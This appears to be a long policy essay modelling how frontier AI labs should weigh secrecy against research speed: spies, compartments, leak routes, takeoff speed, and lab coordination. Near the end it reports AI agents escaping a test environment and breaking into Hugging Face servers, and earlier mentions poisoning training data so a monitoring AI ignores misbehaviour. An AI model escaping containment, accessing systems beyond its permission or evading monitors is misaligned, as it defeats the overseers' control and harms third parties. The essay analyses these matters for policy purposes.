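Even after reducing access tenfold, the lab would probably still have a spy among the people with access. If 1% of staff were spies, the lab could give access to only five people while keeping the chance of including a spy below 5%. To give access to 100 people at the same risk, it would need vetting that reduced the rate to about one in 2,000. Restricting access and vetting staff are therefore unlikely to keep every spy out of a group large enough to do frontier research.

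These figures depend heavily on q, which is little more than a guess. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because an agency with one good source might not recruit another. Fewer labs would then have several spies, so for the same average number of spies, the chance of at least one would be higher than the formula implies. An agency will also look for the best-placed people, so q could rise as the group shrinks. Dean expected the lab's tighter controls to roughly cancel out this extra recruiting effort.

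### How much a spy can pass on

Compartments reduce the loss even if the lab never finds the spy. If 200 people share all of the lab's secrets, a single spy can pass on everything, but dividing the people and secrets equally among ten separate compartments limits each spy to a tenth of them. The chance that a particular compartment of 20 people contains a spy is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, so on average the lab loses 18% of its secrets.

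The table below assumes that 1% of people are compromised, the compartments are equally valuable, and spies pass on everything they can see.

| How 200 people share the lab's secrets | Chance of at least one spy | Average share of secrets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows everything | 87% | 87% |
| Ten compartments, with everyone in one | 87% | 18% |
| Ten compartments, with five people who can see all of them | 87% | 22% |
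| Ten compartments, with everyone in two | 87% | 33% |

Dividing the group into compartments prevents much more loss than halving it. If the lab kept 100 people who all knew everything, it would still lose 63% of its secrets on average. Giving a few people wider access adds fairly little to the loss, so a lab could probably let a small group look across compartments for repeated experiments. But if everyone needs access to a second compartment, the average loss nearly doubles.

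To pass Dean's test, a lab has to prevent almost any important leak. The preventable share depends instead on the average loss. With ten compartments, one spy could take about one of the month's top ten kilobytes, which is right at Dean's limit, while the other nine stayed safe. So a lab could keep failing the test and still save most of the lead that spies would have erased.

In practice, some compartments are worth far more than others, and an agency will aim for those. If one compartment holds half the value and has a 50% chance of containing a spy, the lab loses at least 25% of the total value on average, however well it protects the rest. Technical controls can reduce this loss by slowing a spy down. RAND's example lab has software at ISL3 that flags unusual requests between compartments, so a spy who tries to collect material from several risks getting caught.

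### Secrets the rival would find anyway

A secret's shelf life limits how many months of lead a lab can save by keeping it. If a rival would discover a technique on its own 12 months after the leader did, but a leak would reveal it after 2, even perfect secrecy saves only 10 months.

Most measures will only delay a leak. If D is the number of months before independent discovery, and the leak would happen after L₀ months without the measures and L₁ months with them, then

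months saved = min(L₁, D) − min(L₀, D)

The table shows the effect of measures that delay a leak from two months to eight.

| Rival would find it alone after (D) | Head start a leak would give without the measures | Months the measures save | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 1 month | 100% |
| 6 months | 4 months | 4 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 10 months | 6 months | 60% |
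| 24 months | 22 months | 6 months | 27% |

If a rival would soon have found a technique anyway, delaying its leak prevents the whole loss, but that loss is small. If the rival would have needed two years, the same measures save more months but a much smaller share of the loss. A lab should therefore reserve its strictest protection for insights that a rival is unlikely to find soon, and can accept weaker protection for the many techniques that several labs are close to discovering.

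An insight can also lose its value because the leader finds something better. If that happens before the rival discovers the insight, D is the time until the insight becomes obsolete.

The months in the table are a head start on a single technique, not months of lead. The leakage loss, K, already accounts for that difference and for independent discovery, so reducing p for either reason would count it twice.

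### Add up the routes

The next table combines the estimates. Both the shares of the leakage loss and the percentages stopped are illustrative. The mixed package applies heavy measures to the most sensitive 30% of research and light measures to the rest, and would slow research by about 12%. Its percentages are halfway between those of the other two packages, which assumes that half of the loss would come from leaks in that 30%.

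| Route | Share of the leakage loss | Light measures stop | Mixed measures stop | Heavy measures stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Staff moves | 30% | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| Publications, talk and visible features | 20% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Hacking and recruited insiders | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Preventable share (p) | | 16% | 26% | 37% |

For the mixed package, the sum is

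p = (0.3 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.25) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.26

With a leakage loss of 5 months, light measures would save about 0.8 months of lead, mixed measures 1.3 and heavy measures 1.8. Theft causes only a fifth of the loss in this example, but reducing it accounts for almost half of the lead that mixed measures would save.

The working estimates for K imply slightly different shares, with 41% of the loss from distillation, 41% from leaked insights and 18% from stolen weights. If the loss from leaked insights is 50% from staff moves, 30% from publications and visible features, and 20% from spying, the mixed package stops 25% of the total loss, so using these shares changes the result too little to matter.

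A large error in distillation's share would matter more. If distillation causes half the loss and the other routes shrink in proportion, p for the mixed package falls to 19%. If it causes only a tenth, p rises to 33%. With distillation's share at 30%, perfect control of every other route would stop only 70% of the loss. If a lab also monitored its customers well enough to stop 30% of distillation, it would prevent another 9% of the loss, probably without slowing research much.

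The weighted sum also assumes that each secret leaks by only one route. Suppose a secret has a 50% chance of leaking through a departing employee and a separate 50% chance of leaking through a hacker. The chance that it leaks at all is 75%. Halving the risk from hackers lowers that chance to 62.5%, which prevents only 17% of the expected loss. The weighted sum would give 25%, because it counts secrets that departing employees would reveal anyway. A rival that fails to hack a lab may also try harder to hire its researchers. Measures that close only one route will therefore usually save less than the table suggests.

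## Adjust for takeoff speed and choose when to tighten

So far, the calculation has assumed that the leader's full research speed stays constant. But AI already does part of the research at leading labs, and better AI will probably do more. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI progress accelerates once AI does much of the research. In a fast takeoff, years of progress might fit into months. Whether that strengthens the case for strict secrecy depends on which labs accelerate.

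### Why speed alone doesn't change the answer

A month of lead is worth more when progress is fast. If research runs at five times the old speed, a one-month lead puts the leader's models as far ahead as a five-month lead used to. But each month of lead the lab loses through secrecy is also worth five times as much, so a measure that saves one month and loses two shrinks the lead at any speed.

Suppose a lab has 24 months to go and secrecy would save 3 months. The break-even slowdown is then 11%. If everything runs four times as fast, including the rival's research and the leaks, the lab has 6 months to go and secrecy saves 0.75 months, so the break-even slowdown is still 11%. The steady-flow model gives the same result because its limit depends on the rival's speed relative to the leader's.

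The break-even slowdown does rise if research time shrinks but the expected loss from leaks doesn't. Suppose secrecy would save an average of one month of lead by preventing a theft of weights. With 24 months of research left, that justifies a slowdown of up to 4%. If AI lets the leader finish the same work in 4.8 months and the expected loss from theft is unchanged, it justifies up to 17%.

Other leaks probably do shrink as the time gets shorter. Since a new training run takes about three months, a technique that leaks in the last few weeks may not help the rival in time.

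### Stolen weights can pass on the acceleration

The largest change comes from theft, because a rival with the leader's model can use it for its own research. Suppose AI lets the leader do research at 5 times the old speed. A rival works at the old speed without the leader's weights and at 3 times that speed with them, perhaps falling short of 5 because it has fewer chips to run copies on.

If theft is otherwise certain, the capability gap grows by 5 − 3 = 2 units a month, where a unit is what the leader used to achieve in a month. If secrecy prevents the theft but slows the leader, the gap grows by 5(1 − s) − 1. Secrecy does at least as well as long as

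5(1 − s) − 1 ≥ 2

so the leader can accept a slowdown of up to 40%. If secrecy prevents the theft only half the time, the rival's average speed is 2 and the limit falls to 20%.

More generally,

largest slowdown = fall in the chance of theft × (rival's speed with the weights − rival's speed without them) / leader's speed

Few labs would consider theft certain. If secrecy cuts the chance of theft from 40% to 10%, the limit in this example is 12%. If it cuts the chance from 15% to 5%, the limit is 4%.

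The next table assumes that a theft always gives the rival half of the leader's extra speed, as in the example.

| Leader's research speed | Rival's speed with stolen weights | Limit if secrecy prevents a certain theft | Limit if secrecy prevents it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3 | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 45% | 22.5% |

The limit rises steeply at first, then levels off below 50%. A lab that expects a tenfold acceleration therefore has only slightly more reason to accept a slowdown than one that expects a fivefold one.

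The rival's speed of 1 is the most doubtful number. Chinese labs have their own models, perhaps seven months behind, which also speed up research. If the rival's speed is 3 without the leader's weights and 4 with them, the limit for preventing an otherwise certain theft falls from 40% to 20%.

The limits are much higher when the lead is measured in months. Suppose both sides start level and the milestone takes 30 units of research. The leader needs 6 months and a rival with stolen weights needs 10, so the lead is 4 months. Without the weights, the rival would need 30 months, and the leader could slow down by 77% and still be 4 months ahead. The 77% figure is hard to believe because a rival working for 30 months would build AI that accelerated its research long before the end, so the limits based on the capability gap are the safer guide.

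### Automation changes who needs access and how much delays cost

If AI agents run most of the experiments, fewer people need to see the results. Dean forecasts that access at a leading lab will shrink to about a hundred people. Agents don't take jobs at other companies, and a lab can log everything they do. Restricting a hundred people is also much easier than restricting two thousand.

Losing staff to vetting may also do less harm when AI does most of the research. Suppose AI supplies 80% of a lab's effective research labour. If 20% of the human researchers leave, the lab loses only 4% of its labour. If output varies with the square root of labour, research slows by 2%, compared with 11% when humans do all the work. The true slowdown is probably greater than 2%, because the people still employed in a heavily automated lab are likely to be the ones whose judgment limits progress.

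Approval delays slow research more when experiment cycles are shorter. A one-day wait slows a ten-day cycle by 9%. If agents shorten the cycle to two days and approval still takes one, the slowdown is 33%. A lab that wants strict rules during a fast takeoff has to make its approvals faster.

The draft standard for Security Level 5, RAND's highest level of protection for AI systems, is meant to address this. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in small enclaves where only tested and signed code can run and nobody can write code interactively. AI-generated experiments would run on confined machines outside the enclaves, without full human review of each one. Most of the research could then continue at close to its usual pace while the strictest rules applied to the weights.

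### How much AI speeds up research now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, describes how much work the company hands to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October the agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the same period, so part of the improvement may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

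The agents are much better at some parts of the job than others. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents failed 75% of coding tasks for inference, the work of running finished models. Researchers also complained about the agents' judgment. But OpenAI's staff said Codex, its coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents are therefore beginning to produce the kind of insight a lab would want to protect.

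Task success rates don't measure research speed, but an OpenAI survey gives a rough way to estimate it. The median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60% of a team with agents produces as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. Under the square-root assumption, research then runs about 1.3 times as fast.

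Kwa (2026), a note by a researcher at the evaluation group METR, uses code output as evidence. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of the job, but Kwa's economic models all imply that coding agents alone at least doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with the modelling. Doubling effective output would make research about 1.4 times as fast under the same square-root assumption.

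METR has also estimated the speed of progress directly, after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on a benchmark index since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5–2.8). METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration, which would mean that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

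This estimate has weaknesses. It covers well-specified tasks, and including other developers' models reduces it from 1.9 to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could accelerate other developers.

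The three methods suggest that AI makes research at the leading labs about 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. Under the table's assumptions, a lab could then justify slowing its research by 12% to 21% to prevent a theft that would otherwise be certain. If secrecy cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points, it justifies a slowdown of only 2% to 4%. At the present acceleration, a lab therefore has some reason to protect its weights, but it can't justify heavy measures that slow research by 27%.

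### What models of takeoff assume

The best-known fast scenario comes from Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*. They measure acceleration with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a lab makes algorithmic progress with AI than without it. Their fictional leading lab has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. During 2027, its AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything. They consider it plausible that this happens up to about five times faster or slower, or over roughly two and a half months to five years.

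The multiplier covers only algorithms, which they take to be about half of AI progress. If growth in computing power supplies the other half and doesn't accelerate, a multiplier of 5 makes overall progress three times as fast. The 40% limit in the earlier example still holds if computing power adds equally to both sides' progress, because its contribution cancels out when we compare the two sides.

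*AI 2027* also assumes diminishing returns. If human researchers would use up the available improvements in five to ten years, AI working 100 times as fast would use them up in 18 to 37 days. A month of lead is therefore extremely valuable during those weeks but much less valuable afterwards, when the leader has run out of improvements and the rival is still catching up.

A slower forecast from METR, described in a 2026 policy report by the think tank IFP, uses a simple model in which AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, whereas leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated full automation by 2028. The report adds that full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their present rate. It also notes that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, although METR's assessment at Anthropic came out later.

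Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This could mean that each gain in AI's ability currently produces a further gain only 10% to 20% as large. Those further gains would shrink quickly, for a total of 1.1 to 1.25 times the first gain. Naam still expects very rapid progress, but labs may need better AI just to maintain the pace as ideas get harder to find. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be wrong too.

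These disagreements matter less for secrecy than they might seem to. Someone who rejects an intelligence explosion can still believe that AI doubles the speed of research, which is enough to make stolen weights very valuable. The date of the milestone may matter more than how progress unfolds before it.

### A gradual takeoff favours openness

Suppose the milestone is five years away and progress is steady. Light measures that slow research by 5% would delay the leader by about 3.2 months, compared with 1.3 months when the milestone is two years away. A longer project gives leaks more time to accumulate, but most early leaks won't matter by the end. If a rival would find a typical technique within a year, a technique that leaks in the first year gives the rival no direct advantage by the fifth.

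With a leakage loss of 5 months and a preventable share of 16%, light measures save 0.8 months of lead. The break-even slowdown is 3.2% with two years to go. With five years to go it is only 1.3%, and even light measures lose more lead than they save unless the rival depends on the leader enough to slow down with it.

The benefits of openness also have more time to accumulate over a long horizon. Many groups are likely to find the next few techniques independently, so a lab that hides its version may delay rivals only slightly, and it loses outside criticism and the ideas others would have built on its work. Bostrom's point that able young researchers prefer to publish also matters more over five years of hiring than over one.

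This argument has two limits. If a rival would fall further behind every month without leaks, the lead lost to leaks keeps growing with the horizon, and the break-even slowdown stays roughly constant. A gradual takeoff can also begin close to the milestone. A lab with 12 months of steady work left has a short horizon even in a gradual takeoff, so the case for openness is weaker.

### When to activate strict measures

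Tightening secrecy early slows the leader's research for longer, but waiting risks a theft before the measures are in place. As a made-up example, suppose strict measures slow research by 20%, so each month of work takes an extra quarter of a month. Theft becomes more likely as the models become more valuable, and an early theft takes away less of the lead because the stolen model is out of date by the milestone.

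| Research time remaining | Delay the measures cause in this period | Chance of a theft they would prevent | Lead that theft would take | Lead saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 to 12 months | 3.0 months | 10% | 2 months | 0.2 months |
| 12 to 6 months | 1.5 months | 10% | 5 months | 0.5 months |
| Last 6 months | 1.5 months | 25% | 8 months | 2.0 months |

A lab that activates the measures with 6 months to go gains half a month of lead on average. If it activates them with 12 months to go, it loses half a month, and if it starts immediately, it loses 3.3 months. A break-even test for the whole project could therefore wrongly reject measures that would be worthwhile if activated later.

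If the lab waits until 3 months remain, it saves 1 month and loses 0.75, which is on average only a quarter of a month worse than starting with 6 months left. But that average includes a one-in-eight chance of losing eight months during the wait. A lab can relax rules that it introduced too early, but it can't undo a theft. A leader that needs several months of lead to test its safeguards therefore has some reason to start earlier than it would based on averages alone.

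The thief also has to choose when to act. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders expect that they can steal weights perhaps only once, because the lab will notice and tighten its security. They can take the present model or wait for a better one and risk being shut out. A lab that visibly prepares to tighten might therefore provoke an early theft. In the table, that theft would shorten the lead by two to five months instead of eight, so bringing it forward isn't necessarily bad for the lab if it then secures its later models.

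A lab won't know exactly when it has six months left, so it needs a trigger it can observe. The most relevant one is how much its newest model would speed up a rival. The lab could estimate this by having a few teams work for a month with a model about as good as the rival's best, then comparing their progress with that of teams using the newest model. The lab can wait if the newest model makes little difference, but if it makes research 50% faster, the weights are already very valuable to a thief.

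### Preparation has to start years earlier

The lab can't activate strict measures unless it has already built the facilities and vetted the staff. Thiergart and colleagues therefore limit the first draft of their standard, published in March 2026, to requirements that a lab must plan years in advance. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the standard, wants labs to be able by 2028 or 2029 to activate Security Level 5 within six months of deciding to.

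Some of the preparation is construction. The draft calls for windowless, soundproof rooms with shielding against radio signals, built to standards that the US government uses for intelligence work. It also calls for AI chips that can protect a model's weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. These may take longer than the rooms, because current chips don't fully do this and manufacturers need years to develop such features. A lab therefore has to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

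Vetting also needs its own organization. The draft sets out five levels of sensitivity, with background checks at the lowest and interviews with staff and their references at the highest. It leaves open whether private companies can vet people well enough without the government's help, and that help might require new legal authority. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) judged that US clearance processes were too slow for the AI industry and that extreme compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much. Thiergart concluded that labs would need new systems instead, and wanted the whole infrastructure effort finished within one to two years.

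Less demanding measures can start much sooner. A lab could adopt ISL1 and ISL2, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe as largely extensions of security fundamentals, while it builds the facilities for the higher levels. It could wait to impose the rules that would slow its researchers most.

Preparing strict measures takes money and security engineers but needn't slow research much, so it has a separate break-even test from activating them. Suppose preparation diverts enough effort to lose the lab 0.2 months of lead, and there is a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, in which strict measures would gain 2 months. Otherwise, the lab never activates them. The expected gain is 0.6 months, which exceeds the 0.2 months lost, so preparing is worthwhile even though the lab will probably never use the measures.

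Strict measures take six months to activate, so in the timing example, a lab that wants them in place with six months to go has to decide when about 12 remain. If research is running at five times the old speed, six months of work produces as much progress as two and a half years did before. A lab that waits for clear evidence of a fast takeoff might not finish activating the measures until most of the takeoff is over. Its security team could shorten the delay by rehearsing the change on one project.

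If company leaders are right about full automation by 2028, Security Level 5 might arrive too late even if the SL5 Task Force meets its target of 2028 or 2029. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force considers it likely that labs on the default path will reach the thresholds for automated AI research before they reach Security Level 5. IFP recommends that the US government agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility, which might spare each lab from working out the same design alone.

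### Protect weights first and insights soon after

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that once AI makes AI research ten times faster, a lab strongly needs protection against states stealing its weights. Soon afterwards, it has the same need to protect its algorithmic insights and to guard against unauthorized use of its models inside the company. How urgent these protections are depends on what increases tenfold. If only the amount of research labour does, the square-root assumption implies that research runs at about 3.2 times its original speed.

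This order makes sense partly because a rival with stolen weights can rediscover a lab's other secrets sooner. If a rival would need 12 months to rediscover a technique and stolen weights triple its research speed, it needs only 4. Protecting weights also slows research less than restricting what researchers can discuss.

This order is compatible with Aschenbrenner's view that insights are worth guarding years before weights. The lab can protect its insights lightly from early on, then protect its weights strictly as soon as they could noticeably accelerate a rival. AI already speeds up research by perhaps a third or more, so it would be hard to argue that the newest weights still have only modest value.

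Insights need stricter protection soon afterwards because the rival has less time to find them independently. If a rival needs a year to discover a technique, it will have it by the milestone even without a leak when 24 months remain, but only through a leak when 6 months remain. Each month of leaks also reveals more when research is fast. The lab could apply the strictest rules only to what it discovers during the acceleration and keep the lighter rules for older methods, many of which have probably leaked already.

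## Account for other labs, safety research and outside scrutiny

The calculation so far includes only one leader and one rival. A real leader's domestic competitors know most of the same methods, so a foreign rival can get many of those methods from whichever lab leaks. A longer lead is worth having only if the leader can use the extra months, and secrecy can make that harder.

### Three labs that share most of their methods

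Suppose, with invented numbers, that American labs A, B and C are each two years from the milestone. Methods that all three know account for 80% of the value of each lab's methods, and methods that only that lab knows account for the other 20%. Each lab has an independent 50% chance of leaking any given method it knows to a foreign rival in time to matter. Stricter rules would halve a lab's chance of leaking a method but slow its research by 4%, so it would reach the milestone one month later.

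If a, b and c are the three labs' chances of leaking a method they all know, then

chance that the rival gets it = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

That chance is 87.5% with no extra rules and falls only to 81% if A alone tightens its rules. A halves the risk to its own methods, but those are only a fifth of the total. Averaged over both kinds, the share of A's methods that leaks falls from 80% to 70%, so A stops an eighth of the loss. If A had left the other labs out of its calculation, it would have expected to stop half.

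The table assumes that leaked methods would erase 5 months of lead if nobody tightened.

| Labs that tighten | Preventable share (p) | Lead saved | Change in A's lead over the foreign rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5% | 0.6 months | −0.4 months |
| A and B | 22% | 1.1 months | +0.1 months |
| A, B and C | 36% | 1.8 months | +0.8 months |

If A tightens secrecy alone, it also loses up to a month to B and C, although they learn a little less from A. If all three tighten secrecy, the gaps between them stay the same.

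Improving security at the leakiest lab does the most to reduce the loss from shared methods. If C had a 90% chance of leaking each method, A's rules would prevent only about 1% of that loss, whereas halving C's chance would prevent about 12%. A government that wants to protect the national lead should therefore start with the worst-protected lab that knows the important methods, even if another lab is ahead. Staff moves strengthen the case for starting there, because they gradually turn A's own methods into shared ones.

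### Why labs don't tighten together

If A and B have already tightened, C's lead over the foreign rival grows by about 0.8 months whether or not C joins them, but C gains a month on both A and B by staying out. If all three reason this way, none of them tightens, which is Aschenbrenner's tragedy of the commons.

Zach Stein-Perlman, in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, concludes that strong security requires coordination. The only competitive advantage he sees in acting alone is that the company might become the US government's preferred partner. He found that companies' published plans aimed for less security than they would need to stop the most capable states.

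Coordination is difficult because a lab can't easily prove how secure it is, and each lab will reasonably suspect the others of cutting corners. The safety policies that Stein-Perlman quotes allowed for the possibility that competitors would do less. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous system without them, as long as OpenAI said so publicly and stayed more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind called its measures recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor's conduct made Anthropic's own contribution to the risk small, and would then press the government to regulate.

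Each of these clauses makes sense for a single company, but together they could let one lab's lapse loosen security at the others. Stein-Perlman suggests that labs state what security they would think appropriate if they had no competitors, and admit when they fall short of it. This would hardly slow anyone's research, and it would show how much of the shortfall is due to competition. It wouldn't let the labs check on each other, though. That probably requires an inspector they all trust.

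### One merged project

A government could also end the competition by merging the labs. Hadshar and Davidson point out in a Forethought note that a merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to protect them. But some risks grow with the number of people and buildings, so a large enough project could be easier to attack than the labs it replaced.

Suppose the merged project in the three-lab example adopts the stricter rules. If the risk of a leak depends on the number of separate organizations, each method has a 25% chance of leaking, and the merger and the rules together prevent 69% of the loss. If the risk depends on the number of people, and the project keeps everyone, the chance is 58% and they prevent only 28% of the loss. That is less than the 36% that three separate labs would prevent with the same rules, because everyone in the project can now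 leak methods that only one lab's staff knew before. Compartments could reduce the loss, but they would also give up some of the benefit of merging.

One objection to Hadshar and Davidson is that a merger should reduce the risk if the number of staff stays fixed, since the project has to check one set of software instead of three. That seems right for hacking, but a government that merges the labs to beat China is likely to expand them too. Three labs with 100 employees each might become one project with 1,000.

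Critics also question the worry that a merged project would provoke earlier attacks, since an early thief would get a weaker model. That is less reassuring if security would still be poor when the models become dangerous, and Hadshar and Davidson aren't confident that it would be good by then. They suspect that a merger would do more to keep weights from less capable thieves than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive.

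The effect on speed is just as uncertain. Pooling the labs' chips would speed up research, while bureaucracy and the loss of independent approaches would slow it down. If China responded by merging its own labs, the American project could move faster without gaining any lead.

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power in one project, but they stress how unsure they are. They see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects, either by providing protection or by requiring it. If it can, the case for merging is much weaker, because the labs could get most of the security of a merger and still compete.

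### What the lead is for

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks people who want to beat China to human-level AI what they would do next. The winner might be a year ahead, or two at most, and its success would push other countries to race to catch up. Gwern sees little point in the race unless the winner has a plan for that time.

Secrecy may slow safety research more than other research, which weakens the usual answer that the leader would use the time to make its AI safe. Much safety work consists of testing the newest model by training it in different ways, looking for dangerous behaviour and trying to get past the systems that monitor it. Researchers don't yet have a general theory that would let them do this without the model, and every extra person with access is another way for the weights to get out. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model,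 may be slowed most because it can require exporting a lot of data about the model's internal activity, and a lab that protects its weights has to restrict large exports.

To see how much this matters, suppose that secrecy increases the lead overall, after subtracting the delay. The leader can do more safety work during its lead only if

slowdown of safety research < months of lead gained / (original lead + months of lead gained)

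If secrecy extends a lead from seven months to eight, it can slow safety research by up to 12.5% before the leader gets less done than it would have without secrecy. If research slows by 20%, the leader does 6.4 months' worth of work in the eight months, which is less than the original seven but still enough for Bostrom's developer, who needs six. If it slows by 30%, the leader does only 5.6 months' worth, and Bostrom's developer can't finish despite the longer lead.

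Secrecy also reduces the safety work done before the milestone. If it slows a lab's research by 4%, a milestone 24 months away takes 25 months to reach. If it slows safety research by 20%, the lab reaches the milestone with 20 months' worth of safety work done instead of 24.

The reply is that poor security can defeat safety measures anyway, because a thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model. Stein-Perlman adds that if rivals can immediately steal AI that greatly speeds up research, the developer can't give safety much priority without losing the race.

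Instead of taking the weights, an attacker could tamper with training data so that the AI that monitors other AIs ignores a certain kind of misbehaviour. A lab can limit what leaves its secure network, but researchers have to keep bringing in large amounts of this data. A model the lab believes is safe might be an easier target, since the lab would probably supervise it less closely.

This reply is convincing about protecting weights and training data, but much less so about keeping one team's methods secret from another. Secrecy between teams does little to prevent sabotage, and it makes it much harder for safety researchers to learn how the company trained the model they are testing. A lab could reduce this conflict by giving safety researchers access to more compartments than other staff have.

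### The case for openness

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues against developing the most advanced AI in secret. He used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless, and he thinks the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public doesn't. He notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He proposes that labs publish their most relevant internal measurements, let employees describe how the company uses its own AI, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to internal models.

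All of this would also help competitors, who would learn which research directions work, find it easier to raise money, and have more models to distil. How much this would speed them up is uncertain, which is also why K is so hard to estimate.

Openness lets more people check a lab's judgment. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by an evaluator at METR, describes in unusual detail how METR assessed AI companies without it. METR had to explain in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish related to the risk of misbehaving AI, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a very small group at METR could discuss the material, and when more colleagues saw it, they raised many new considerations. In a separate exercise, one employee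 worked for three weeks without being able to tell his manager how it was going.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes the opposite arrangement. The United States and China would jointly regulate AI development, and almost everything an AI researcher can see, including code, designs and experiments, would be public. Model weights would stay protected. All information leaving a research data centre would pass through a connection limited to about one megabyte per second, and a copy would be made public. At that rate, transferring a two-terabyte set of weights would take 23 days.

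The drawback is that the methods spread. The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this scheme, compared with 47% if auditors released only edited reports and 14% if researchers lived on site and couldn't communicate with anyone outside. It concedes that its staff aren't security experts. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that companies would lose enormously valuable secrets and the United States would lose a large part of its lead.

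Covert projects could use the leaked methods too, and Plan A relies on chip controls to limit these projects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments could track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report the claim that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. If everyone has the same methods and a covert project has the missing 1.5% of chips, the open projects have about 66 times its computing power.

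That ratio is less reassuring than it looks because the open projects would be holding back under the agreement, while a covert one could use any published method, including those the others had agreed not to use. A sufficiently efficient method might make even a small cluster dangerous, and nobody can withdraw a method once it is public. The plan relies mainly on restricting research into such methods, which would work only if the inspectors recognized them early.

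Plan A is therefore not a good reason for a single lab to publish its methods today. Without an agreement and control over chips, the lab would lose its lead and gain only scrutiny. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's creators put the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how rules about information can conflict with outside scrutiny. In July 2026, the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Around the start of October, it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, two of whom had worked on the investigation.

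OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It has not disclosed specifics. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

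The researchers give a different account. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, and says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without giving an example. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, and denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni add in their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

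The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Almost all the detail comes from the people who lost their jobs, and OpenAI hasn't released the records it holds. Both sides may also be sincere. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was developing its policies in real time. A researcher could therefore have believed he was following the rules while his employer believed he had broken them.

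For secrecy, the unclear rules may matter more than the verdict. According to the letter, former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals are preventing conversations that OpenAI never meant to forbid, which preserves no lead. Nobody has measured this effect. The letter recommends that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, and OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

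### Outsiders inside the lab

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models from inside the company. Six people from Apollo will work there for four months with limited access, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

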